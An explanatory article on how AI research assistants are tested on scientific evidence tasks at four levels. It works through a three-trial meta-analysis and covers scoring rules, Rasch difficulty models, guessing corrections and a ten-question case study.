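# Testing AI research assistants on evidence tasks of rising complexity, from extracting facts to combining studies

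## The four kinds of evidence task, shown on one small example

An AI research assistant answers questions using scientific papers that the user supplies or that it searches for itself. The questions range from the sample size of one trial to what a whole literature shows. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys how scientists use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It divides an assistant's work into retrieval, extraction, question answering and synthesis, and places all of it under close human direction.

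The clearest use for such a system is the systematic review, a study that finds, appraises and combines all the research on a question by a method fixed in advance. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes the process. A team writes a protocol, searches databases, screens every record against set criteria, extracts the key data from each study that qualifies, assesses the quality of those studies and combines their results statistically. This can take more than a year, and about 15% of the data items that reviewers extract contain errors, most of them minor. In a 2022 survey of 253 reviewers, health technology assessors and guideline developers, 89% had used some automation tool. Many later stopped using their tools, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a given tool performed.

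A tool may perform better on some steps of a review than on others because the steps are different kinds of work. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) provides a checklist for reporting systematic reviews, with separate entries for collecting data, judging each study's flaws and combining results. An assistant could be good at collecting data but poor at combining results. Zhang and colleagues think this is roughly the situation. In their view, better scores on extraction or question answering do not automatically lead to trustworthy literature surveys, because a survey writer must also decide how to combine, weight and generalise the evidence. A single average would hide these differences, so people who build tests report a score for each level of task.

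*Causal-Enhanced AI Agents for Medical Research Screening* (Ngo and Rahgozar, 2026) used four levels of task in a small test on exercise and dementia, and they work well as a general scheme. Factual extraction means copying one stated fact from one paper, such as how many weeks an exercise programme lasted. Within-document comprehension means interpreting one paper or drawing on several parts of it. For example, one question in the test asks what improvements patients with Alzheimer's disease showed after remote rehabilitation. Cross-document comparison means setting matching facts or findings from several papers side by side, such as which studies used a particular memory test and on whom. Evidence synthesis means reaching one conclusion from several studies, weighted by their size and quality. The paper's example is "What is optimal exercise duration for cognitive improvement?"

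These levels vary between tests. Zhang and colleagues use three, taken from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals, and they put questions about one paper and questions across papers in the same level. Ngo and Rahgozar define six levels, with meta-analysis at the top, above the four they tested. So a "synthesis" score from one test may cover work that belongs to a different level in another.

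The example uses two more terms. Meta-analysis is the statistical combination of results from two or more separate studies, as defined by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter in the handbook of Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews. Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design have distorted its result.

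### Three trials of one exercise programme

Suppose three research teams each test the same exercise programme on older adults with memory problems. Each team randomly assigns people to the programme or to their usual routine, and later gives everyone the same memory test. The mean difference is the exercise group's average score minus the comparison group's, so a positive number favours exercise. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves that difference from its true value. The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean difference to 1.96 above it, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when this interval excludes zero.

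| | Trial A | Trial B | Trial C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 64 | 260 | 140 |
| People at the final test | 64 | 256 | 100 |
| Mean difference (points) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Standard error | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 95% interval | 0.04 to 3.96 | −0.48 to 1.48 | −0.57 to 2.57 |
| Risk of bias | Low | Low | High |

A factual extraction item could ask how many people were randomised in Trial B. The reference answer, the one scored as correct, is 260. A plausible wrong answer is 256, the number who took the trial's final test. Both numbers appear in the paper, probably within a few lines of each other, so an assistant could give the wrong one without fabricating anything.

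For within-document comprehension, the item might be "What is the risk of bias in Trial C's result, and why?" Reviewers usually judge this with RoB 2, a tool explained in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024). It has five domains: the randomisation process, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the result to report. Reviewers rate each domain as low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall judgement is normally the worst of the five ratings, though "some concerns" in several domains can also add up to high risk.

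In Trial C, 40 of the 140 people left before the final test. Of those, 32 were in the exercise group, and most of them left because their health was getting worse. The people who remained in that group were therefore the fitter ones, which makes the programme look more effective than it was. The reference answer is "high, because of missing outcome data". A plausible wrong answer is "low, because a computer assigned people at random and the staff could not foresee the next assignment". The facts in that answer are true, but they all come from the methods section. The dropouts are reported in the results, and a reader needs both sections.

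Unlike 260, this reference answer is also a judgement. Higgins and colleagues let reviewers override the tool's proposed verdict if they justify the change. Cochrane's standards require at least two people to assess each study independently and to define in advance how they will handle disagreements. A test builder's reference answer falls short of those standards if it relies on one person's verdict.

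A cross-document comparison item could read, "Give the 95% interval for each trial and name the trials with a statistically significant result." The correct intervals are in the table, and only Trial A has a significant result. An assistant could plausibly pair a number with the wrong paper. If it reads each number correctly and makes no arithmetic errors, but attaches Trial B's standard error of 0.5 to Trial C, it will calculate Trial C's interval as 0.02 to 1.98 and wrongly answer "Trials A and C".

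The evidence synthesis item is the one a patient or doctor would care about: "Taken together, what do these trials show about the programme's effect on memory?" Its reference answer takes longer to work out.

### Pooling the trials, with and without the biased one

Counting significant results is an unreliable way to combine the three trials. Only one had a significant result, so a count would suggest that the programme probably does not work, even though all three estimates favour exercise. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call this method vote counting based on statistical significance and class it as unacceptable. A small trial can miss a real effect because it has too few participants, and the count then treats it as evidence against the effect. Two trials with identical estimates could even be counted differently if only one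 had enough participants. Unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate, the method's chance of detecting a real effect shrinks towards zero as studies accumulate.

Meta-analysis takes a weighted average instead. In the common inverse-variance method, as Deeks and colleagues set it out, each study's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so that precise studies count for more:

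$$\text{pooled estimate} = \frac{\sum Y_i W_i}{\sum W_i}, \qquad W_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2}$$

Here $Y_i$ is the mean difference in trial $i$, $SE_i$ its standard error and $W_i$ its weight. The weights are:

- Trial A: 1 / 1.0² = 1
- Trial B: 1 / 0.5² = 4
- Trial C: 1 / 0.8² = 1.5625

The weights sum to 6.5625. Multiplying each mean difference by its weight gives 2.0, 2.0 and 1.5625, which sum to 5.5625. The pooled estimate is 5.5625 / 6.5625, or 0.85 points. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the summed weights, about 0.39, and the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 1.61. Trial B carries 61% of the weight. A plain average of the three estimates would be 1.17, because it gives the small Trial A the same weight as a trial four times its size.

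By this calculation the programme works, since the interval excludes zero, although only one of the three trials showed that alone. However, the calculation ignores what is wrong with Trial C. Without Trial C, the weights sum to 5 and the products to 4, so the estimate is 0.80, which is almost unchanged. The standard error rises to 0.45 and the interval becomes −0.08 to 1.68. This interval includes zero, so the evidence no longer rules out that the programme does nothing.

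The result in the reference answer depends on how reviewers handle the flawed study. Cochrane's *RoB 2* (2020), a training webinar on the tool, sets out three options. Reviewers can restrict the main analysis to studies at lower risk of bias, present separate results for studies at lower and higher risk, or pool everything and discuss the flaws in words. The presenters discourage the last option when studies differ in their risk of bias, as they do here. Pooling everything doesn't reduce the flawed study's weight, so the combined estimate looks more precise than it should and may be biased. Abstracts also often omit the caveats. The choice between the other two options depends on how much bias the reviewers fear and how much precision they would lose by leaving studies out.

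The result in this example is close to the threshold for statistical significance, and it seems right that nobody should care much whether an interval starts at 0.08 or −0.08. A good reference answer would reflect this. It might read: "The best estimate is a benefit of about 0.8 points. The two sound trials cannot rule out no effect, and the result becomes statistically significant only with a trial at high risk of bias." Deeks and colleagues recommend this kind of check, called a sensitivity analysis, in which reviewers repeat the calculation under a different reasonable decision and treat the finding with caution if it changes. An assistant that answers "Yes, the programme works, by 0.85 points (0.08 to 1.61)" has done the arithmetic correctly but skipped the appraisal.

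The result can also depend on the method of analysis. The calculation above is a fixed-effect analysis, which usually assumes that all the trials estimate the same underlying effect. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to differ from trial to trial. In its simplest version, the DerSimonian and Laird method, the result for all three trials stays at 0.85, because their estimates differ by no more than would be expected by chance. For Trials A and B alone, it becomes 1.00, with an interval of −0.39 to 2.39. An item writer who wants a single number must therefore specify both the trials and the method in the question. Otherwise, the test will mark some defensible answers wrong.

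### The parts of a graded test

The example already contains most parts of a graded test: source papers, items (each a question with its papers, reference answer and scoring rule), and a report that gives a score for each level. *SciDocBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows these parts at full size. Experts wrote 124 questions about 116 papers from five scientific fields. For each question, they recorded the source documents, the reference answer, the location of the evidence and the scoring method, and a second person checked that the papers supported the answer. Each question has four versions, in English or Chinese and with the papers as page images or extracted text.

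The scoring rule matters because some rules give credit to wrong answers. Exact match accepts only an answer identical to the reference after simple clean-up, which suits a bare number. A common alternative for short answers is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (here the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer). Take the extraction item on Trial B, with "260 participants" as the reference. The wrong answer "256 participants" has one matching word out of two, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The correct answer "The trial randomised 260 participants" scores only 0.67, because its extra words lower its precision (the clean-up drops "the"). It is strange for a wrong sample size to earn half marks, and an average would hide it. Wu and colleagues chose a method for each question. They used fixed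 rules for 57 questions and a language model as judge for 66. The remaining question asked for a transformed image, and for that one they compared the output of the model's code.

Wu and colleagues report scores by type of task, in seven groups rather than four levels. In September 2026 the best of the 13 models they tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 62.6 out of 100 overall, and no model led in more than two groups. Models were persistently weak at cross-document synthesis, as one would expect, but also at extracting a whole structured record rather than a single fact. Before the test, the team had four strong models attempt every candidate question and kept only the questions that at least one of them did not answer fully correctly. Claude Opus 5 would therefore presumably score higher on a reviewer's ordinary questions. A group's score is also only a rough figure if it is based on a handful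 of items.

Tests also differ in who finds the papers. Wu and colleagues supply everything that a question requires, so a wrong answer must come from how the model read or reasoned. In other tests, the assistant must search. In the test by Ngo and Rahgozar, the assistants with a search tool drew on a fixed collection of 234 abstracts, and human assessors marked separately whether each system had found and used the collection. Without that separate mark, a failed search can look like failed reasoning. Suppose that an assistant finds Trials A and C but misses Trial B. Pooling the two correctly gives a benefit of 1.39 points, with an interval of 0.17 to 2.61. The interval excludes zero, and the benefit is much larger than the full set of trials supports. An assistant that searches only abstracts could also miss details within a trial. The abstract of Trial C might well give the 1.0-point difference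 and leave out the 32 people who dropped out of the exercise group.

Supplying the papers makes errors easier to trace, but it also removes a large part of a reviewer's job, including screening out studies that do not belong. A high score on a supplied-papers test is evidence that the assistant reads papers well, but gives little indication of whether it would have found the right three trials.

### From single papers to long reports

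Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) introduced QASPER in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*. They believed it was the first question-answering test in the academic domain to use entire papers instead of abstracts. It has 5,049 questions on 1,585 papers about language processing. People in the field wrote the questions after reading only a paper's title and abstract, so that they asked about things they did not yet know, and a separate group answered them and marked the supporting passages. About a tenth of the questions have no answer in the paper, so the test also checks for abstention, the ability to recognise that the answer is not there. When Dasigi and colleagues scored people's answers against one another's, the F1 score was 60.9, partly because two people rarely choose the same words. The best model of 2021 scored at least 27 points lower.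 In a sample of 100 questions, about a quarter of the individual reference answers were wrong, although 98 of the questions had at least one correct answer.

Questions that span several papers came next. M3SciQA (2024) has 1,452 questions that draw on the figures and text of multiple papers, and MEBench (2025) has 4,780 that span multiple documents. Tests of long written output overlap with these in time. SciReviewGen (2023) used more than 10,000 literature reviews, but it scored a model's review largely by how closely its wording resembled the original. SurveyBench (2025) added human ratings, and PaperScope (2026) tests "deep research", in which an AI agent works through many documents. Older tests are also still in use. In October 2026, *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, a study of search methods, reused QASPER to measure how well a system finds the right passage. It kept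 4,303 questions after filtering, 43% of which cite more than one paragraph as evidence. The filter removed the unanswerable questions, so this version of QASPER can't measure whether a system abstains when it should.

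## Measurement theory: what makes a task harder and what a level score can mean

An assistant that scores 90% on factual extraction and 60% on evidence synthesis may find facts well but have trouble combining studies. These two scores are not enough to support that conclusion, because a synthesis item usually differs from an extraction item in many ways at once. This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score on a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) provides evidence for claims about the ability in question.

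### What changes from one level to the next

At least six things tend to change between the lowest level and the highest. The three exercise trials show all of them.

| | Extraction: how many people did Trial B randomise? | Synthesis: what do the trials show together? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to join | One | At least six (three mean differences, three standard errors), plus the risk of bias |
| Papers | One | Three |
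| Length of input | One paper | Three papers |
| Inference | None | Weighting the trials and deciding what to do about Trial C |
| Disagreement between sources | None | Only Trial A has a significant result |
| Answer format | A number | A few sentences |

The middle levels change only some of the factors that make a task harder. Within-document comprehension requires more inference than extraction but still uses only one paper, while cross-document comparison uses several papers and sometimes requires no more inference than extraction.

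Test designers often change the answer format as tasks get harder. *EAIRA* (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for testing research assistants at Argonne National Laboratory that uses multiple-choice questions for factual recall and open answers for advanced reasoning. This is practical because multiple choice is quick to mark and open answers show more of the reasoning. But an assistant that doesn't know the answer can still guess the right option on a multiple-choice question, and guessing helps much less on an open one, so some of the fall in its score would come from the change in format.

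When several factors that make a task harder increase together, you can't tell from the scores which one is responsible for a drop. If a score falls by 30 points while the input triples in length and the number of facts goes from one to six, length might account for all, some or none of the drop. Adding more items of the same kind would measure the drop more precisely, but it wouldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of facts.

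*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) partly separates the factors that make a task harder. It rates 101 research tasks on three scales, each with three levels: breadth (one source or topic, two to five, or more than five), nesting (how many steps depend on earlier steps) and exploration (how much the user leaves unspecified). The three commercial research agents tested, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, scored lower as nesting deepened. Scores also fell as breadth increased, but less steeply. Long chains of dependent steps may therefore matter more than the number of sources, a difference that a single complexity label would have hidden. The evidence is fairly thin, because there are 27 possible combinations of levels, with fewer than four tasks per combination on average, and tasks with different nesting also had different subjects.

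### A blueprint that varies the factors separately

A test builder can avoid the problem by planning items as a grid. Suppose that each exercise trial counted injuries in both its groups, that Trial B reported them separately for its three sites, and that no paper adds its own figures together. Four kinds of question then vary the number of facts and the number of papers independently:

| | All facts in one paper | Facts spread over three papers |
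|---|---|---|
| Three facts to add | Injuries in the exercise group at Trial B's three sites | Injuries in the exercise groups of Trial A, Trial C and one site of Trial B |
| Six facts to add | Injuries in both groups at Trial B's three sites | Injuries in both groups of Trial A, Trial C and one site of Trial B |

Every answer is a single number, and every question needs only addition. To vary the input length, the builder asks each question twice, once with 20,000 words and once with 100,000. Papers on unrelated trials fill the input to the set length, so one-paper questions come with as much text as three-paper questions.

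Comparing the rows gives the effect of the number of facts, and comparing the columns gives the effect of spreading them over several papers. The grid also shows combined effects, such as long inputs lowering scores only when the facts are in different papers. With 50 questions in each of the four cells, each row or column comparison is between 100 questions and 100 others. At scores near 70%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is up to 13 points either way, so a grid of this size would detect a large effect but probably miss a 5-point one. Comparing input lengths is usually more precise because the short and long versions use the same questions.

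The other three factors are easier to test with matched pairs. For answer format, the builder could ask for the number of injuries and, separately, whether there were more than 20. For inference, one version of Trial C's paper could state that the dropouts bias its result, while another leaves the reader to work that out. For disagreement, the builder could edit one trial's result so that it conflicts with the rest. Because these edited papers are artificial, good performance on them is weaker evidence about real reviews, but that seems acceptable in exchange for knowing what caused an error.

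### Ladder, chain or separate skills

Even with the factors separated, the relationship between the levels matters, and it could take at least three forms. The levels could be a ladder, where any system that passes a higher level also passes the lower ones. They could be a chain, where a higher task is made up of lower ones and fails if any of them fails. Or they could be separate skills, where being good at one is weak evidence of being good at the others.

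The best way to tell these apart is to pair each synthesis item with an extraction item about a fact that the synthesis needs.

| | Synthesis right but its fact wrong | Effect of supplying the correct facts | Consequence for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Almost never | No prediction | A good synthesis score implies good extraction |
| Chain | Almost never | Most synthesis errors disappear | Checking the facts also protects the conclusion |
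| Separate skills | Fairly often | Most synthesis errors remain | Each level needs its own check |

Averages alone can't do this. Suppose an assistant attempts 100 such pairs and scores 90% on extraction and 60% on synthesis, as at the start of this section. On a perfect ladder, it gets both items right in 60 pairs, only the extraction item in 30, neither in 10, and never only the synthesis item. If the two skills are independent, the expected counts are 54 pairs with both right, 36 with only extraction, 6 with only synthesis and 4 with neither. Both cases produce the same level scores, so a report that gives only those scores leaves out the information needed to tell them apart.

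A chain also allows a numerical prediction. If a synthesis needs five facts and the assistant reads each correctly 90% of the time, independent reading errors alone would lower the synthesis score to 59%. Those errors could therefore explain an observed score of 60%, and supplying the five facts should raise it close to 100%. If the score stays near 60% even then, the assistant is failing at combining the studies. For example, it may copy all three trial results correctly but then decide by counting the significant ones, an error that better reading won't fix.

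A correct synthesis can be hard to interpret. The assistant may remember a published conclusion from its training data and get the synthesis right without reading anything, which would make synthesis look like a separate skill. It may also reach the right conclusion by luck, or despite a small error in one of the facts. A no-documents baseline, the assistant's score when it must answer without the papers, helps detect remembered conclusions.

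### The Rasch model and measured difficulty

Test builders usually assign levels by judgement: an expert reads the question and decides that it looks like synthesis. The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, instead estimates difficulty from the answers. It gives the probability that assistant $m$ answers item $i$ correctly as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

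where $\theta_m$ is the assistant's ability and $b_i$ the item's difficulty. Both are on the same scale, and only the difference between them matters. An assistant whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. With one unit of ability more, the chance is 73%, and with one unit less it is 27%.

Equal falls in percentage points therefore don't mean equal increases in difficulty. The extra difficulty that cuts a 95% chance of success by 5 points, to 90%, would cut a 60% chance by about 18 points, to 42%.

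The formula does not use the level labels, so it provides an independent check on them. The builder gives every item to many assistants, marks each answer right or wrong, and uses software to find the abilities and difficulties that best explain the results. The builder then compares the difficulties with the labels. If the labels track difficulty, average difficulty should rise from one level to the next, with limited overlap. If many synthesis items are easier than a typical extraction item, the label is a poor guide to difficulty, although it may still describe the kind of work correctly. Tests for people are checked in the same way. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares the measured order of items about computers and mobile devices with the order expected from their content, in which scanning for malware should be hardest and sending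 a file easiest.

The check needs many assistants, preferably unrelated ones. *RIDE* (2025), a study of maths problems, found that difficulty estimates from 11 models in one family, Qwen, agreed poorly with both the models' accuracy and human ratings. The 13 models that Wu and colleagues tested on SciDocBench would also be a small sample. Items that all the assistants get right, or all get wrong, add nothing to the check. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) found 148 such items among 406 questions about Indian financial regulation.

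Wrong reference answers cause a different problem, because they make items look extremely hard. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a way to distinguish these items from ones that are hard but correct. Stronger models agree with the reference more often than weaker ones when an item is hard but correct, and less often when the reference is wrong. They applied this method to 114 models and about 21,000 items. A check that relied on GPT-5.4 and other strong models found wrong references in 95% of the 200 most suspicious items. Some of the other flagged items had no single best answer.

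Debatable reference answers are a particular concern for evidence synthesis, where the reference answer is often a judgement. If a third of the synthesis references are debatable, the level will look hard for reasons unrelated to the assistants. A strict judge also makes every item look harder. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which can estimate the judge's severity separately from the task's difficulty.

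### Do human and model difficulty agree?

Pall's test comes closest to checking the levels used here. Its 160 easy questions require one extraction, its 182 medium questions require several clauses or a calculation, and its 64 hard questions involve several documents or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell from easy to medium to hard for only three of the 12 models, most of which date from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the sharpest fall, from 83% to 69%, but this may partly reflect the marking, since it ranked tenth under string matching and first when a model judge marked the answers. The type of task was a better guide to difficulty than the level, as numerical reasoning was hardest for most models, with an average score of 67%. The passages were at most 500 words long, so the result may not carry over to whole papers.

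Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the Rasch model to the answers of thousands of models on general tests of science, mathematics and reasoning. They then compared the resulting difficulty estimates with human measures such as school grade, expert rating, number of reasoning steps and a question's place in Bloom's taxonomy, the scheme from which Zhang and colleagues took their levels. Most of the correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56, for answer length in one set of maths problems, and 0.49, for reasoning steps in another. Reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 in the first set, but that set contained only problems from the top difficulty grade, which would weaken any relationship. A third-grade question about a ball pushed in the direction it was already rolling ranked in the hardest tenth of its test, while an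 eighth-grade question about dams ranked in the easiest tenth.

The difficulties that Kordi and colleagues measured seem to reflect how hard the questions really are for models. Newer Qwen3 models, which were not used to estimate difficulty, also scored lower as measured difficulty rose. The order of the questions barely changed when the team used only a quarter of the models, though that quarter still included more than 1,000 models.

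Other studies find more agreement between people and models. In *RIDE*, models tended to do worse on maths problems that people rated harder (rank correlation −0.52). *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language, with individual models between 0.30 and 0.57. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested sentences that mislead the reader at first and found that larger models ranked them more as people did. However, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI marking of short answers, found that agreement among human markers did not reliably predict how well a model would agree with them.

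Expert difficulty labels can match what people find hard. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), American school pupils did best on the maths problems that experts had called easy and worst on those called hard. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) predicted human difficulty ratings from models' internal states, with a correlation of about 0.88 on competition maths, but predicted difficulty based on models' own performance much less accurately. So a model's internal states can reflect what people find hard even though its mistakes follow a different pattern.

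A correlation of about 0.5 means that the human ranking accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the model ranking. None of these comparisons uses whole scientific papers, where the correlation could be higher or lower. Until someone measures it, the level an expert assigns to a task is a reasonable first guess at how hard the task will be for an assistant.

### Correcting for guessing

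Differences in answer format have a partial remedy. Suppose an assistant knows the answers to a share $k$ of the items and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of guessing right. Its score is $p = k + (1 - k)c$, and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

If the extraction items are yes/no questions, $c$ is 0.5 and a score of 90% becomes (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 80%. If the synthesis items need open answers that nobody could guess, $c$ is zero and a score of 60% doesn't change. The gap between the levels shrinks from 30 points to 20. The correction also doubles the margin of error for yes/no items, because it divides by 0.5.

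The formula assumes that the assistant either knows an answer or guesses at random, always answers, and has the same chance of success on every guess. Each of these can fail:

- An assistant that rules out two of four options and picks between the others has a 50% chance of guessing right, so a correction based on 25% is too small.
- A tempting wrong answer can push the chance of success below the nominal rate, as Land and Bikel point out. If an item asks whether Trial C's risk of bias is high or low, an assistant that reads only the methods section will say "low" nearly every time. A correction based on 50% is then too large.
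- An assistant that abstains when it doesn't know gets no lucky points, and the correction would take away points that it earned.

The right value of $c$ also depends on the mix of answers. In Pall's test, 53 of the 62 questions about contradictions have the answer "No", so a program that always answers "No" scores 85.5%. The models averaged 91.5%, and two of the 12 scored below that program. The adjusted average is 83% with $c$ at 0.5 but only 41% with $c$ at 0.855.

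Some open answers can be guessed too. Many synthesis items have only three plausible conclusions: the treatment helps, it harms, or the evidence is unclear. If an assistant guesses evenly among them, $c$ is one third and a score of 60% becomes 40% after correction. The gap between extraction and synthesis would then be 40 points, larger than the gap between the raw scores. It would be sensible to report both the raw and corrected scores, along with $c$ and the reason for choosing it.

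### What benchmark builders do about validity

Few tests check for these problems. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, published up to 2024. Most (78%) defined the ability they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About 81% used exact match for at least some items. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence that the test was valid. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers often had to make judgements. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

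Bean and colleagues recommend that test builders define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models having seen the items in training, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the test's validity. Several of these recommendations apply to level scores. If an ability has parts, builders should test the parts separately, which for synthesis would include reading the results, judging risk of bias and weighting the trials. If a test demands a strict output format, builders should test whether models can produce that format at all. Error analysis matters most, because a low synthesis score is evidence of poor synthesis only if the model's mistakes are in the synthesis. If most of the mistakes are misread standard errors, the score mainly measures reading.

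*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by the second author of that review (Kearns, 2025), takes a statistical approach based on two criteria from psychology. Convergent validity means that tests of the same ability agree with one another. Discriminant validity means that they agree less with tests of other abilities. If the levels measure different abilities, two synthesis tests should rank assistants more similarly than a synthesis test and an extraction test do. If every pair of tests agrees equally well, the four level scores may all measure one general ability.

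Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles. A standard factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities behind many scores, produced one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation. This factor rose with model size, and Kearns concludes that it mostly stood in for size. Kearns's own method includes size explicitly, corrects each score for guessing and converts the result to log-odds. It produced three main factors, explaining 41%, 36% and 14%. The first appears in fairly small models and covers counting and simple parsing. The second appears in larger models and covers reasoning steps and common sense. The third, found mostly in the largest models, covers keeping track of things over many steps. The factors apply to different tasks, as separate skills would, although the order in which they appear resembles a ladder.

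Model size may matter less here than Kearns suggests. A version that used converted scores but left out size produced almost the same factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion seems to have split the dominant factor. If so, the choice of scale alone can determine whether a set of scores looks like one ability or several. Kearns's method also predicted scores on unseen tasks with a lower average error than a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant.

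The puzzles were all multiple choice and none involved a scientific paper, so we still don't know whether the four levels of evidence task form a ladder, a chain or separate skills. A similar analysis of evidence tasks would need at least two tests of each level and far more assistants than the dozen or so that Pall and Wu and colleagues tested.

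## A case report: ten questions at four levels

The four levels come from a preprint that Ngo and Rahgozar posted in January 2026. The study used ten questions, few enough to check one by one. Its abstract reports 95% accuracy and no fabricated claims for their assistant, against 34% accuracy for a chatbot without the papers.

The source material was 234 abstracts on exercise for older people with dementia or cognitive impairment. Three systems answered each question once. The first, GPT-5-mini, is a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, and it answered without any documents. The second, LightRAG, turns the abstracts into a network of linked facts and searches it before answering. The third, CausalAgent, is GPT-5-mini with instructions to search before every answer and to draw diagrams of cause and effect. It uses LightRAG as its search tool, so the two systems are closely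 related.

Human assessors scored each answer from 0 to 10. A 9 or 10 meant the answer was correct and complete, a 5 or 6 that it was partly correct, a 2 or 3 that it contained major errors or fabrication, and a 0 that it failed completely. CausalAgent scored 95 out of 100, LightRAG 94 and the chatbot 34. The table averages the scores of the two systems that had documents.

| Level | Questions | With documents | Without documents | Gain (points) |
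|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual extraction | 3 | 100% | 33% | 67 |
| Within-document comprehension | 3 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Cross-document comparison | 2 | 85% | 0% | 85 |
| Evidence synthesis | 2 | 87.5% | 45% | 42.5 |

In the "with documents" column, scores are perfect on single papers and lower on several, but this is weak evidence that performance declines with complexity. CausalAgent lost five marks in the whole test and LightRAG six, each on just three questions, so one badly worded question could account for much of the difference.

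### What the questions ask

The table below paraphrases all ten questions. The last column is a judgement from their wording, not a result of the study.

| Level | Question | Answerable without the papers? |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Length in weeks of the VIVIFRAIL exercise programme | Possibly, from memory |
| Extraction | Sample size of "the 36-week study" | No |
| Extraction | Tool for the main cognitive outcome in the telerehabilitation study | By guessing a common test |
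| Comprehension | Improvements from telerehabilitation in Alzheimer's disease | In general terms |
| Comprehension | VIVIFRAIL's findings on intrinsic capacity | In general terms |
| Comprehension | What was unusual about the telerehabilitation method, and why | In general terms at best |
| Comparison | Programme lengths in the "first three studies" | No |
| Comparison | Which studies used the MMSE, a short cognitive test, and on whom | Not for this collection |
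| Synthesis | Best duration of exercise for improving cognition | Partly |
| Synthesis | Which assessments are common, and what this suggests | Partly |

The worst question is the one about the "first three studies". A collection of 234 abstracts has no natural order, so "first" could mean first in the file, first published or first in the search results. Ngo and Rahgozar attribute the lost marks at this level to possible discrepancies in identifying those studies. The fall from 100% to 85% is poor evidence that the assistants were worse at comparison, because they may have picked the wrong three studies and compared them correctly.

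The MMSE is so common in dementia research that a complete answer to the question about it might list dozens of studies, but each of CausalAgent's searches returned at most 20 passages, plus some of the linked facts. CausalAgent could therefore get a low mark because of this limit, or a high mark because the assessor accepted an incomplete list.

Neither synthesis question clearly requires synthesis in the sense used here. The question about common assessments asks for a tally and a comment. The question about duration could require weighing trials by size and quality, but a model can also answer it from general knowledge of exercise advice, and the chatbot earned some of its synthesis marks that way. It also produced its one major fabrication on the synthesis questions.

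A model may also have memorized some extraction answers. The chatbot scored 10 on one extraction question and 0 on the other two. The 10 was plausibly for the question about VIVIFRAIL, because published papers describe the programme. For example, *Effect of a multicomponent exercise program and cognitive stimulation (VIVIFRAIL-COGN) on falls*, the protocol of a related trial, describes a 12-week version. A reader who has not seen the collection could not tell which study "the 36-week study" refers to.

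### Why every level needs a no-documents baseline

The chatbot scored 0% on comparison because it didn't have access to the collection of studies. Nobody can compare the first three studies in a collection without having the collection. The chatbot refused to answer five of the ten questions, and the marking gave refusals no credit, although refusing was the right response to some of them. To find out whether GPT-5-mini can compare studies, an experimenter would have to give it the right abstracts and ask again.

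*Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (2026) includes that condition. It tested how well two small Gemini models could label 100 biomedical claims as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information. The models scored 55% and 59% without documents, and 86% and 79% when given the right abstracts. With a single automatic search, they scored 53% and 49%, no better than without documents. A reader who saw only the 53% might have credited the search for those correct answers.

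The no-documents score also changes how the four levels in the Ottawa study compare. Comparison has the lowest score with documents but gains the most from them, while synthesis gains the least. If the chatbot's no-documents score is used as the chance of success without reading, the previous section's correction for guessing leaves comparison at 85% but lowers synthesis from 87.5% to 77%, which puts it below comparison. Because these two levels have only two questions each, the new order is no more trustworthy than the old one, but the change shows how much the ranking depends on the baseline.

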